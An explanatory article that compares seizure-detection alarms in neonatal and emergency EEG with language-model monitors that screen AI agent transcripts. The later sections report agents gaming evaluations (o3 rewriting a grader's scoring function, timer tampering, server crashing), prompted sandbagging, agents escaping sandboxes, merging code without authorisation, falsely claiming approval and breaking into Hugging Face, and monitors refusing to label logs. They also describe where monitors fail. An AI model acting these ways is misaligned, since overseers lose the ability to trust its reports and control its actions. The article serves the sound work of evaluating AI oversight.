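Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested the detector in a randomized trial at eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a later review, describes this trial as the only published multicentre randomized one of its kind. The researchers analysed data from 258 babies. Staff could see the EEG and aEEG of every baby, but for half of them a bedside laptop also displayed the detector's probability graph and sounded an alarm when the probability reached 0.5. The team chose this high threshold because frequent false alarms might lead staff to distrust the alarm or silence it.

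Each hour, staff recorded whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later read every recording in full. They counted a seizure only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds, because experts often disagree about shorter ones. An hour also counted as recognised if staff gave antiseizure medicine during that hour or the next.

| | With the detector | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Babies with seizures identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
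| Babies without seizures wrongly identified | 15 of 96 (15.6%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) |
| Seizure hours identified | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |
| Hours marked by staff that had no seizure | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) |
| Babies without seizures given unneeded medicine | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

Staff identified a lower proportion of the babies with seizures when they had the detector, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The detector did help them recognise more of the hours in which seizures occurred, by 20.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 37.1). The trial had been designed to detect a gain of 25 points.

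The two results are compatible because a baby counted as identified after one marked hour or one dose of medicine, and experienced staff could usually identify babies by that standard without the detector. The detector was more useful for detecting later seizures. This could matter for treatment, since a higher seizure burden is associated with worse long-term outcomes.

Staff in each group identified 177 seizure hours, so the groups differed only in how many they missed, which was 91 with the detector and 214 without it. A few babies with very many seizure hours could produce this gap. Pavel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole babies rather than single hours when they calculated the confidence interval, which is one reason it is so wide.

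All six babies missed in the detector group had 40 minutes of seizures or less in total. The detector gave no alarm for two of them, whose seizures were weak and confined to a small area. The validation had also found that the detector was poor at detecting such seizures. Pavel and colleagues attribute the other four misses to short seizures.

At weekends, staff identified 73.2% of seizure hours with the detector and 36.7% without it. On weekdays, the figures were 63.5% and 46.8%. Fewer EEG specialists work at weekends, so this suggests that the detector helps most where expertise is scarce. But the researchers made the comparison after the trial, and all eight hospitals were experienced with newborn EEG. Nobody has shown the same benefit in hospitals without that experience.

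The effect on medication is also unsettled. In the earlier validation, 25 of 78 doses of antiseizure medicine were given after at least 90 minutes without a seizure. The detector would have supported only six of those 25, which suggested that it could reduce unnecessary treatment. In the trial, however, babies without seizures received unneeded medicine more often when staff had the detector, by 6.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.3 to 13.5). Pavel and colleagues call the detector safe because they found no significant increase, but the interval includes substantial increases.

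After the validation, Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016) examined which seizure features the detector relied on and used the results to improve it (*In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*). But the original validation states that the software should only highlight areas for review, not decide whether a baby is having seizures.

### Alarms on rapid EEG headbands

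Emergency departments often have neither a technologist to attach a full set of electrodes nor a specialist to read the result. Rapid EEG devices are designed for these situations. The Ceribell system, for example, has a pocket-sized recorder and a ten-electrode headband that emergency staff can fit themselves. Its software, Clarity, divides the recording into ten-second segments, classifies each by whether it contains seizure activity, and calculates the seizure burden, which is the share of seizure segments in the past five minutes. According to *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, an alarm sounds when the seizure burden exceeds 90%.

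Five minutes contain 30 segments, so at least 27 must show seizure activity for the burden to reach 90%. A continuous four-minute seizure fills 24 segments, or 80%, and does not trigger the alarm. One-minute seizures that recur every five minutes do not trigger it either, because they never raise the burden much above 20%. Yet they total 12 minutes an hour, which amounts to status epilepticus. A newer component of the software checks separately for this pattern and for any seizure that continues for ten minutes.

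The company's own validation, *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, used 353 recordings from six American hospitals. The review *From prehospital care to the emergency department* gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 60% at a burden of 10%, and describes the software as suited to screening rather than definitive diagnosis. It also describes a study by Sheikh and colleagues of 235 recordings, in which an automated estimator had 86% sensitivity and 79% specificity for a burden above 10% in the first two hours. Both results are for a much lower threshold than the 90% alarm.

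*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a less encouraging evaluation by Villamar and colleagues of 21 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest. An epileptologist who read the raw headband EEG found seizures in four patients, two of whom had status epilepticus. The software detected none of these seizures. With only four patients, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 60%, but it shows that a recording without an alarm can still contain a neurological emergency.

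Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), who included several of the software's developers, agreed in their reply, *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm*, that artificial intelligence was not ready to replace neurologists. They wrote that the software "was never designed to replace trained clinicians". In an emergency department at night, however, staff may have to decide on treatment before any trained reader has seen the EEG.

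The newest test, *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), is larger. It ran version 7 of Clarity on 604 consecutive recordings from three hospital systems. Several of its authors work for Ceribell. Five to seven experts read each recording, and a majority found status epilepticus in only eight (1.3%).

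The software identified seven of the eight, a sensitivity of 87.5%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to nearly 100%. Its specificity was 93.9%, which implies about 36 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six was correct. Among the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of the experts agreed, the software raised two true alarms and 28 false ones.

Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. The software gave alarms far more often for recordings in which experts saw isolated seizures or strongly abnormal patterns than for other recordings, and a specialist might want to see patients with those findings anyway.

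The absence of an alarm was more informative. Of roughly 560 recordings without one, one (about 0.2%) met the experts' definition of status epilepticus. The others could still contain shorter seizures, which the alarm is not designed to find. The experts also read only the headband's eight channels, so any seizure the headband failed to pick up would be missing from the reference standard too.

The software's score is also uncertain because the experts disagreed with each other. One reader recognised only one of the eight cases of status epilepticus. Another recognised all eight but wrongly flagged about 83 other recordings, more than twice as many as the software. When Alsherbini and colleagues formed every possible panel of three from the five experts who had read all the recordings, the number of cases to score the software against ranged from 4 to 18.

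### Guidance, and the cost of waiting

The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's *Consensus Statement on Continuous EEG in Critically Ill Adults and Children* (Herman, Abend and colleagues, 2015) gives bedside staff a limited role. Intensive care nurses may act as "observers", who watch the patient on video and sometimes the quantitative displays, and alert technologists and physicians to changes. These "first responders" cannot substitute for qualified technologists in reviewing the EEG. Specially trained technologists may review the displays and choose segments for later analysis under a physician's supervision. An alert from a nurse should therefore lead someone to open the raw EEG. Swisher and colleagues expected that trained EEG readers would then recognise most of the false positives.

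A trained reader may not be available. According to the Society's statement, "monitoring" usually does not mean continuous analysis, because hospitals lack the staff and specialists read the recording only at intervals. The Society considers delayed recognition better than none, but delay may also harm patients. In Duke Health's *Spotting Nonconvulsive Seizures Sooner Could Speed Time to Treatment*, Christa Swisher warns that nonconvulsive seizures may further injure brains that are already damaged. At one community hospital included in *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, emergency staff recorded 55% of their rapid EEGs outside normal working hours, and nearly two-thirds of the recordings with seizures came from those hours.

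A moderately accurate reader who checks the EEG often can notice seizures sooner than an excellent reader who checks it rarely. Suppose a specialist reads the EEG every six hours and misses nothing. If a patient's seizures begin at a random time, the specialist notices them after three hours on average. A nurse who checks the display every hour and has a 74% chance of recognising a seizure each time would notice after about 51 minutes on average, if the patient has seizures every hour and one miss does not make the next more likely. That is 129 minutes sooner, close to the 132 that Kaleem and colleagues measured, although real schedules vary. It is still unclear whether earlier detection improves patients' recovery. In its statement, the Society found too little evidence on outcomes to set firm practice standards even for continuous EEG.

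The nurse's advantage also depends on having repeated chances to detect seizures. If a patient has only one seizure, it appears in one hourly display, and the nurse has a 26% chance of missing it. If the nurse misses it, only someone who reads the earlier EEG can find it.

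## Searching agent test transcripts with keywords and language models

Organisations that test AI agents are also short of expert readers. They give a model dozens of tasks, repeat each one several times, and collect thousands of transcripts, far more than their staff can read, so they search them with software. According to Dubois and colleagues, much of what these organisations have learned has appeared only in blog posts and internal reports. Many of the searches are for refusals and cheating, because both distort test results, but the same methods can be used to search for unsafe actions.

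### Counts, keywords and scanners

The summary of a log that takes the least computation is a count, such as the number of messages, errors or tool calls. Software can count these in every transcript, but a count discards all the words. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. The task may also have been easy, so a reader has to open the log to find out.

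A keyword search finds only the words on its list. It works well for text that a computer always prints the same way, such as "permission denied", but less well for anything an agent can phrase freely. It also ignores context, so a search for "sorry" finds both refusals and apologies for typing errors.

A language-model scanner reads the transcript and answers a set question about it, such as whether the agent refused the task. It can recognise a refusal phrased in unfamiliar words. But it answers only that question, so a scanner that looks for refusals will correctly report none when an agent steals a password. Developers often cut long transcripts into chunks, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. This can put a command in a different chunk from the instruction that prohibited it.

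Scanners also make mistakes that a simpler program could not. Dubois and colleagues report that some scanners start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, refuse to grade it, or describe content that it does not contain. Software always draws the same spectrogram from the same EEG, but a scanner may give different answers when run twice on the same log, and how much they vary is still an open question.

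### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute combined all of these methods in a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times. Each puzzle required the agent to find a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noticed that some models were refusing or giving up. They then used software to measure how often this happened.

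Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages. For one model, which the Institute calls B4, about 30% of the transcripts were around 800 messages long. Staff opened these and found that 95% of B4's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually typed them into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. Transcript length alone could not show whether the model was refusing or working on the task, but it led staff to logs where reading a few lines made this clear.

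A keyword search gave the same figure for B4, finding an exact phrase of refusal in 30% of its transcripts. The phrase appeared in 10% of transcripts from another model, B5, and 31% of B5's transcripts contained a notice that the request had broken the developer's usage policy. The search worked well for B4 because the model kept repeating itself. B4 did not engage with at least 30% of its attempts, so the Institute could not tell from the results whether the model could solve those puzzles.

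The Institute also ran a language-model scanner on some of the transcripts, covering ten solved and ten unsolved puzzles. The two newest models, including B5, almost never triggered it. This is weak evidence that B5 behaved well, because the scanner read only the comments that the models wrote between tool calls, and more than three-quarters of B5's were empty. The Institute also had not validated the scanner's labels.

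### Refusals that a keyword search missed

Dubois and colleagues, from the Institute and several other testing organisations, had the same problem while working through an example for their guide. They searched puzzle transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read the logs, they found that models, especially those of different generations, refused in many ways, and that some clear refusals contained none of the three keywords.

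The researchers replaced the search with a scanner that chose between four labels:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, in which the agent objects but makes real progress
- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, in which it keeps refusing and never tries

They checked the scanner on 400 transcripts. It chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time, and on the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998. The F1 score combines sensitivity (*s*) and positive predictive value (*v*):

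F1 = 2*sv* / (*s* + *v*).

An F1 of 0.998 requires precision and recall to both be at least 99.6%. No EEG detector described above comes close, but finding refusals was also an easier task. Refusals are usually obvious to anyone who reads the log, and a single researcher supplied the labels, so disagreement between experts could not limit the score.

The score also depends on the definition of a refusal, and a scanner can agree almost perfectly with its labels even when the definition behind them is incomplete. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned a puzzle by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

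### Cheating on government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its old test logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it works in practice.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a method in which three language models read each transcript. They also receive a list of known ways to cheat on that test, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the agent's score, and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant messages. The software averages the scores and reports a case if the average is at least 5. One overconfident model therefore can't normally trigger a report alone, but a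 cheat that only one model notices can also go unreported.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models became much more reliable reviewers when given the intended solution to each puzzle. Before that, they had marked legitimate solutions as cheating, because the flags in these puzzles can be hidden in so many ways. While developing the tool, staff deliberately used "overzealous" reviewers that marked, for example, every internet search, and then discarded the false alarms themselves. Guided EEG review also accepts extra false alarms and relies on people to discard them.

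| Test | How agents cheated | Share of logs solved this way |
|---|---|---:|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

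In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular vulnerability to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

These percentages are lower bounds. People confirmed every successful cheat in the table, but CAISI acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. Random spot checks would probably have missed rare cheats. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, producing 2,490 logs. In two of those logs, o3 succeeded by looking up later code. A random sample of 100 logs would have had only an 8% chance of including at least one of these two.

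Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at the flag in at least one Cybench puzzle, but no guess was right. A developer interested in how agents behave might want to count these attempts, while one who only wants accurate test scores can ignore them.

Later work suggests that such lower bounds can be far below the true count. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as previous audits had. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts and has an agent compare them, which can reveal a violation that no single log contains. For example, one session might request a script that encrypts every file on a computer, and another might request a message demanding a bitcoin for the key. Each request could have an innocent purpose, but together they amount to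 ransomware, and a scanner that reads one log at a time misses the connection.

### METR's labelled transcripts

To measure a monitor's sensitivity, researchers need transcripts that people have already checked. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a collection called MALT for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Most of the misbehaviour in MALT is either reward hacking, in which an agent tries to get a high score by breaking or ignoring the rules of the task, or sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

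| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reward hacking without prompting | 103 |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 |
| Harmless, checked by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not checked | 8,229 |

(The collection also has a few dozen unprompted examples of other behaviour, such as giving up early. Some transcripts have more than one label.)

METR expects about 6% of the unchecked transcripts, or roughly 490, to have the wrong label. It therefore tested monitors only on transcripts that staff or contractors had reviewed.

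METR found MALT's 103 real examples of reward hacking by looking for abnormal scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "patch", and having language models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed each case. Hacks that these methods all missed are not among the examples, so a monitor's sensitivity on MALT may be higher than its sensitivity to all reward hacking, which is a form of verification bias.

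The sandbagging examples are largely artificial. METR found no natural cases of the more serious kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or find excuses not to do them. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit out the mentions. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Few sandbagging agents would state their intent so openly. METR warns that real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, in which case nobody could recognise it from a single log.

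For the monitor, METR split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that each one showed the language model what the task was. The model gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. GPT-5 did best overall. The highest AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for spike detectors, was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. There were only about a hundred examples of reward hacking, so the 95% confidence interval for the 87% figure runs from roughly 80% to 92%.

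The monitor detected reward hacking about as well when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning, since reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code. It detected sandbagging less well without the reasoning, because an agent that fails on purpose may produce the same work as one that tries and fails.

Some of the missed hacks were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, replaced the computer's clock function with one that shrank every measured time by a factor of 1,000. It described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A person reading those lines of code would probably have noticed the cheat, but anyone relying on the monitor's explanation would have had no reason to read them.

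### The 2026 re-test

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

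Newer models can't be the only reason detection of reward hacking improved, because GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR withheld about a third of MALT from the public to keep the tasks secret. Detection of sandbagging hardly changed in a year. A likely reason is that some of these logs contain little evidence of sandbagging for even a more capable monitor to find.

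All of Hall and Thompson's auditors recognised one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that could solve a programming problem. The model discovered that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It also explained this in its reasoning, which made the auditors' work easier. The auditors still missed some trickier cases. Together with METR's clock example, these misses suggest that reviewers shouldn't expect a monitor to miss only the subtle cases.

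Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 produced no results because they refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. If a developer's software recorded a refusal as "no misbehaviour found", it could miss misbehaviour in a log that was never screened. Logs about hacking or stolen passwords may be especially likely to provoke refusals, and they are among the ones a developer most needs to check.

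Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Logs from real use are in some ways harder to judge than test transcripts, because there is usually no official solution for comparison and the user may have given permission that the log doesn't record. But they provide evidence of behaviour that no test was designed to provoke. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. Some agents merged code into a project without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

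### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off across 22 models. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, gaming the rules of a task, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt insists on a wrong one.

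The monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Yang and colleagues asked for a yes or no in one prompt, and for quotations as evidence as well in another. The table gives the results for four of the monitors.

| Monitor | Missed, yes/no | False alarms, yes/no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
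|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

With the evidence prompt, all four monitors missed less, but three of them raised many more false alarms. This seems to conflict with the advice of Dubois and colleagues, who recommend quotations to reduce false claims. The two may be compatible, because the evidence prompt also gave the monitors a much broader task, which was to look for anything that "could degrade safety or reliability".

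These false-alarm rates are far above 5%, but they can't be compared directly with the MALT results. Many of the benchmark's examples are answers to questions rather than agent logs, and Yang and colleagues mainly tested inexpensive models, most of which are now well behind the best. However, a developer with millions of long logs to scan may still need an inexpensive model.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. With the yes/no prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations but 33% of the sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of the safety violations and 18% of the gaming. A monitor that does well on one kind of misbehaviour therefore may not do well on another.

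Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can widen the gap between how well it detects that misbehaviour and how well it detects other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, and it raised false alarms on 3% of the harmless code. But the trained model missed 86% of cases where a model gamed a coding task.

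### Measuring prevalence and catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they could test are not a feasible way to catch nearly all misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for measuring how common it is. The million sessions from the first section, 100 of them unsafe, support the first half of this conclusion. A false-positive rate of 5% gives about 50,000 false alarms. An auditor that catches 98% of the unsafe sessions correctly flags 98, so about one flag in 510 is correct. At five minutes per log, one person would need two years to read all the flagged logs.

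OpenTools reports a much lower ratio from the re-test, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real detections. With a 5% false-positive rate, this ratio would occur if 3% to 4% of all sessions contained misbehaviour. The ratio would be much higher for behaviour that is hundreds of times rarer.

The second half of the conclusion also depends on how common the behaviour is. The first section's correction for estimating prevalence from the share of sessions flagged needs an accurate false-positive rate, *f*. MALT has only 1,014 checked harmless transcripts, and a measured rate of 5% on that many is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 6.5%. The next table shows the effect of assuming 5% when the true rate is 4% or 6%, with sensitivity at 98% throughout.

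| True share of sessions with misbehaviour | Estimate if *f* is really 4% | Estimate if *f* is really 6% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 29.2% | 30.8% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | −1.1% | 1.1% |

The auditor would be excellent for measuring a behaviour as common as B4's refusals, at 30%, and good enough for a rough estimate at 5%. At 2%, the rate Transluce reports for each of its two behaviours, the estimate could be less than half the true rate or 50% too high. At 0.01%, or 100 sessions in a million, the auditor is useless, because an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate amounts to more than 10,000 sessions in a million.

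Human readers can improve the last estimate by reading a random sample of the 50,000 flagged sessions. A sample of 1,000 would take about 83 hours to read and would contain two real cases on average. If readers found exactly two, the developer could estimate about 100 real cases among all the flags, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to about 360. This is imprecise, but it would rule out a rate anywhere near 1%. The estimate would still exclude unsafe sessions that the auditor missed.

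Comparing two models, or two months, is easier in principle. If the false-positive rate is the same in both sets of logs, it cancels out when the developer subtracts one set's share of flagged logs from the other's. But the rate can change for reasons unrelated to the agents' conduct. When CAISI clarified the rules in its task instructions, its review tool produced fewer false positives. A developer who rewrote the instructions between two tests could therefore see fewer flags even if the agents cheated as often as before.

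## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents for coding and research, and other models review the logs of that work. Misbehaviour in these logs is unplanned and occurs among a great many harmless sessions, whereas researchers had gathered or provoked the misbehaviour in the previous section's test collections. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning that the monitor reviews an action after the agent has carried it out. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers this kind of monitoring. An offline monitor can cut an incident short, but it can't prevent the first harmful step.

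### The system of March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that relied mainly on one strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The system covered 99.9% of the traffic from internal coding agents, and most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local setups. It had access to all of an agent's inputs and actions, including its written reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

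The monitor found agents that too readily tried to get past restrictions that blocked the user's goal. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. In the strangest case, an automated job had sent a model hundreds of requests for the time, and the model began to answer with instructions to delete login keys. OpenAI attributed this to confusion rather than a serious attack, though some readers of its account were not convinced. The company had seen no sabotage or sandbagging in real use.

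How reassuring that is depends on the monitor's sensitivity, for which there was little evidence. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had noticed independently. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. An OpenAI researcher replied to a similar objection that models currently reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, so a monitor should detect a model planning to evade it. The researcher added that deliberate attacks on the monitor were a high priority.

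Readers also worried that OpenAI's newest model was in effect monitoring itself. The researcher agreed that this needed watching and said that several monitors, including older models, read each log.

In July OpenAI reported trouble with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary, quotes much of the company's report. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's own instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub project. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then followed the task's instructions. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, retrained the model and added monitoring that could stop a session in progress.

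To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated all the remaining misses low severity. The commentary expresses more concern about them. One was a command to kill every process the agent could reach, and a timeout happened to limit the damage. That miss was minor in terms of the harm done, but a reviewer who grades severity by what the agent attempted might rate it higher.

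OpenAI also concluded that each step in a long log can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A monitor that scores one action at a time would have trouble noticing this.

### The five stages

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with four automated layers and a human response:

1. Probes score the model's internal activity while it works.
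2. A second model, the reviewer, reads the log.
3. An investigative agent takes up the cases that the reviewer passes on.
4. An automated investigation checks other records besides the log.
5. Human responders decide what to do, if possible before the incident escalates.

The probes are the cheapest part. For each token a language model processes, it computes long lists of numbers known as activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

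score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*h* is the sum of their products, and *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives 0.95. Researchers fit the weights to activations from labeled logs, much as software fitted SpikeNet's filters to experts' votes.

Such a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token if it reads 10,000 activations. A reviewer model that uses 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion calculations per token. The agent has already computed the activations, so running probes on everything is practical for a developer.

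Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Such a probe doesn't depend on the agent admitting anything in its written reasoning. But its output is a single number which, like a flame on a spectrogram, doesn't explain what happened, so a person or another system has to read the log. The probe also responds best to the kinds of behaviour in its training data, and a new kind may produce a different or weak signal.

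A reviewer can read the log to compare what the agent did with what its instructions allowed, but sometimes the log is not enough. A login may look unauthorized because someone granted the permission elsewhere, and an agent's report that it deleted nothing may be false. A record that the agent did not write, such as a server's login history, can settle either question. EEG readers make a similar check when they compare a suspicious rhythm with the baby's breathing and pulse.

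### Why a random 5% goes on to the reviewer

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. To see what this adds, take again a million sessions of which 100 are unsafe, and suppose that the probes flag 80% of the unsafe sessions and 2% of the harmless ones. (These two rates are invented for the illustration.)

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
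| Flagged by the probes | 80 | 19,998 | 20,078 |
| Random 5% of the rest | 1 | 48,995 | 48,996 |
| Never reach the reviewer | 19 | 930,907 | 930,926 |

The random sample is more than twice as large as the flagged group but contains only one unsafe session. It is therefore a very inefficient way to catch misbehaviour, raising the share of unsafe sessions that reach the reviewer only from 80% to 81%. It is better at catching behaviour that an agent repeats. If the probes miss the same behaviour in 20 sessions, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

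The stronger reason for sampling is to avoid verification bias when measuring the probes' sensitivity. Each unsafe session the reviewer finds among the unflagged logs represents about 20 that the probes missed. Developers can also add these sessions to the probes' training data.

The sample still has a weakness, because a model judges it. If the model recognises four-fifths of the cases that the probes miss, the estimate of the probes' misses will be a fifth too low. If the model and the probes both miss the same kind of behaviour, examples of it in the sample will go unnoticed. Having people read part of the sample would reduce this problem but take a lot of their time. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

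### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tested the system on incidents it already had on record. The system flagged 79.6% of them as urgent and about 10% at lower alert levels, where the alerts might have waited for attention. It raised no alert for the remaining 10% or so.

Three reviewer models flagged 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of incidents as urgent. If these are simple shares of the same set of incidents, the set must contain at least 93, the smallest number that gives all three percentages. With 93 incidents, the reviewers would have flagged 19, 59 and 74, and the 95% confidence interval for the best reviewer would run from about 70% to 87%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the best reviewer and the worst.

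Because that gap is so large, a sensitivity figure applies only to the combination of monitor and model that was tested. When a developer switches to a cheaper or newer reviewer, the old result no longer applies. A developer may also lose sensitivity by choosing a more independent reviewer. Replacing the best of the three reviewers with the worst, perhaps because the best was too closely related to the agents it monitored, would lose about three urgent alerts in four. Hall and Thompson ask whether a company's model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, and have begun to study the question.

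Part of the gap may come from how readily each reviewer calls a case urgent. The four readers of Neurotrend in the EEG study differed in this way, and the most sensitive reader also raised the most false alarms. A reviewer that marked every session as urgent would score 100% on this test, so interpreting the results also requires the rate of urgent alerts on harmless traffic.

A more basic problem with recorded incidents is that people had already found them. Suppose that 200 incidents occurred and people found 93 of them. The system flags 74 of those 93, but only 32 of the other 107, which are harder to see. Its true sensitivity is then 53% (106 of 200), while a test on the recorded incidents shows 79.6%. The proportions are made up, but such a test is likely to overstate sensitivity, because the features that led people to an incident also help a monitor detect it.

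According to the commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the agents that left their sandboxes in the July incidents mostly did so to deliver their results, which is conspicuous. The commentary adds that agents may also have left for other reasons without anyone finding out.

OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, which partly solve this problem because the testers know about every attack they have planted. But a planted attack may be cruder than a real one, so Pavlou and colleagues' warning about studies that compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls applies here too.

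OpenAI has also begun to publish incidents regularly. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. The reports are useful as case histories, but they can't show how often such behaviour happens, because OpenAI selects which cases to write up.

### The July attack, replayed

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI later ran the October monitoring system on a replay of the attack, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox.

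A half-hour delay is shorter than in most of the screens described so far. Neurologists in intensive care may not open a recording for hours. But 200 agents working in parallel would do 100 hours of work before the alert, and more while a responder read it and decided how to stop them.

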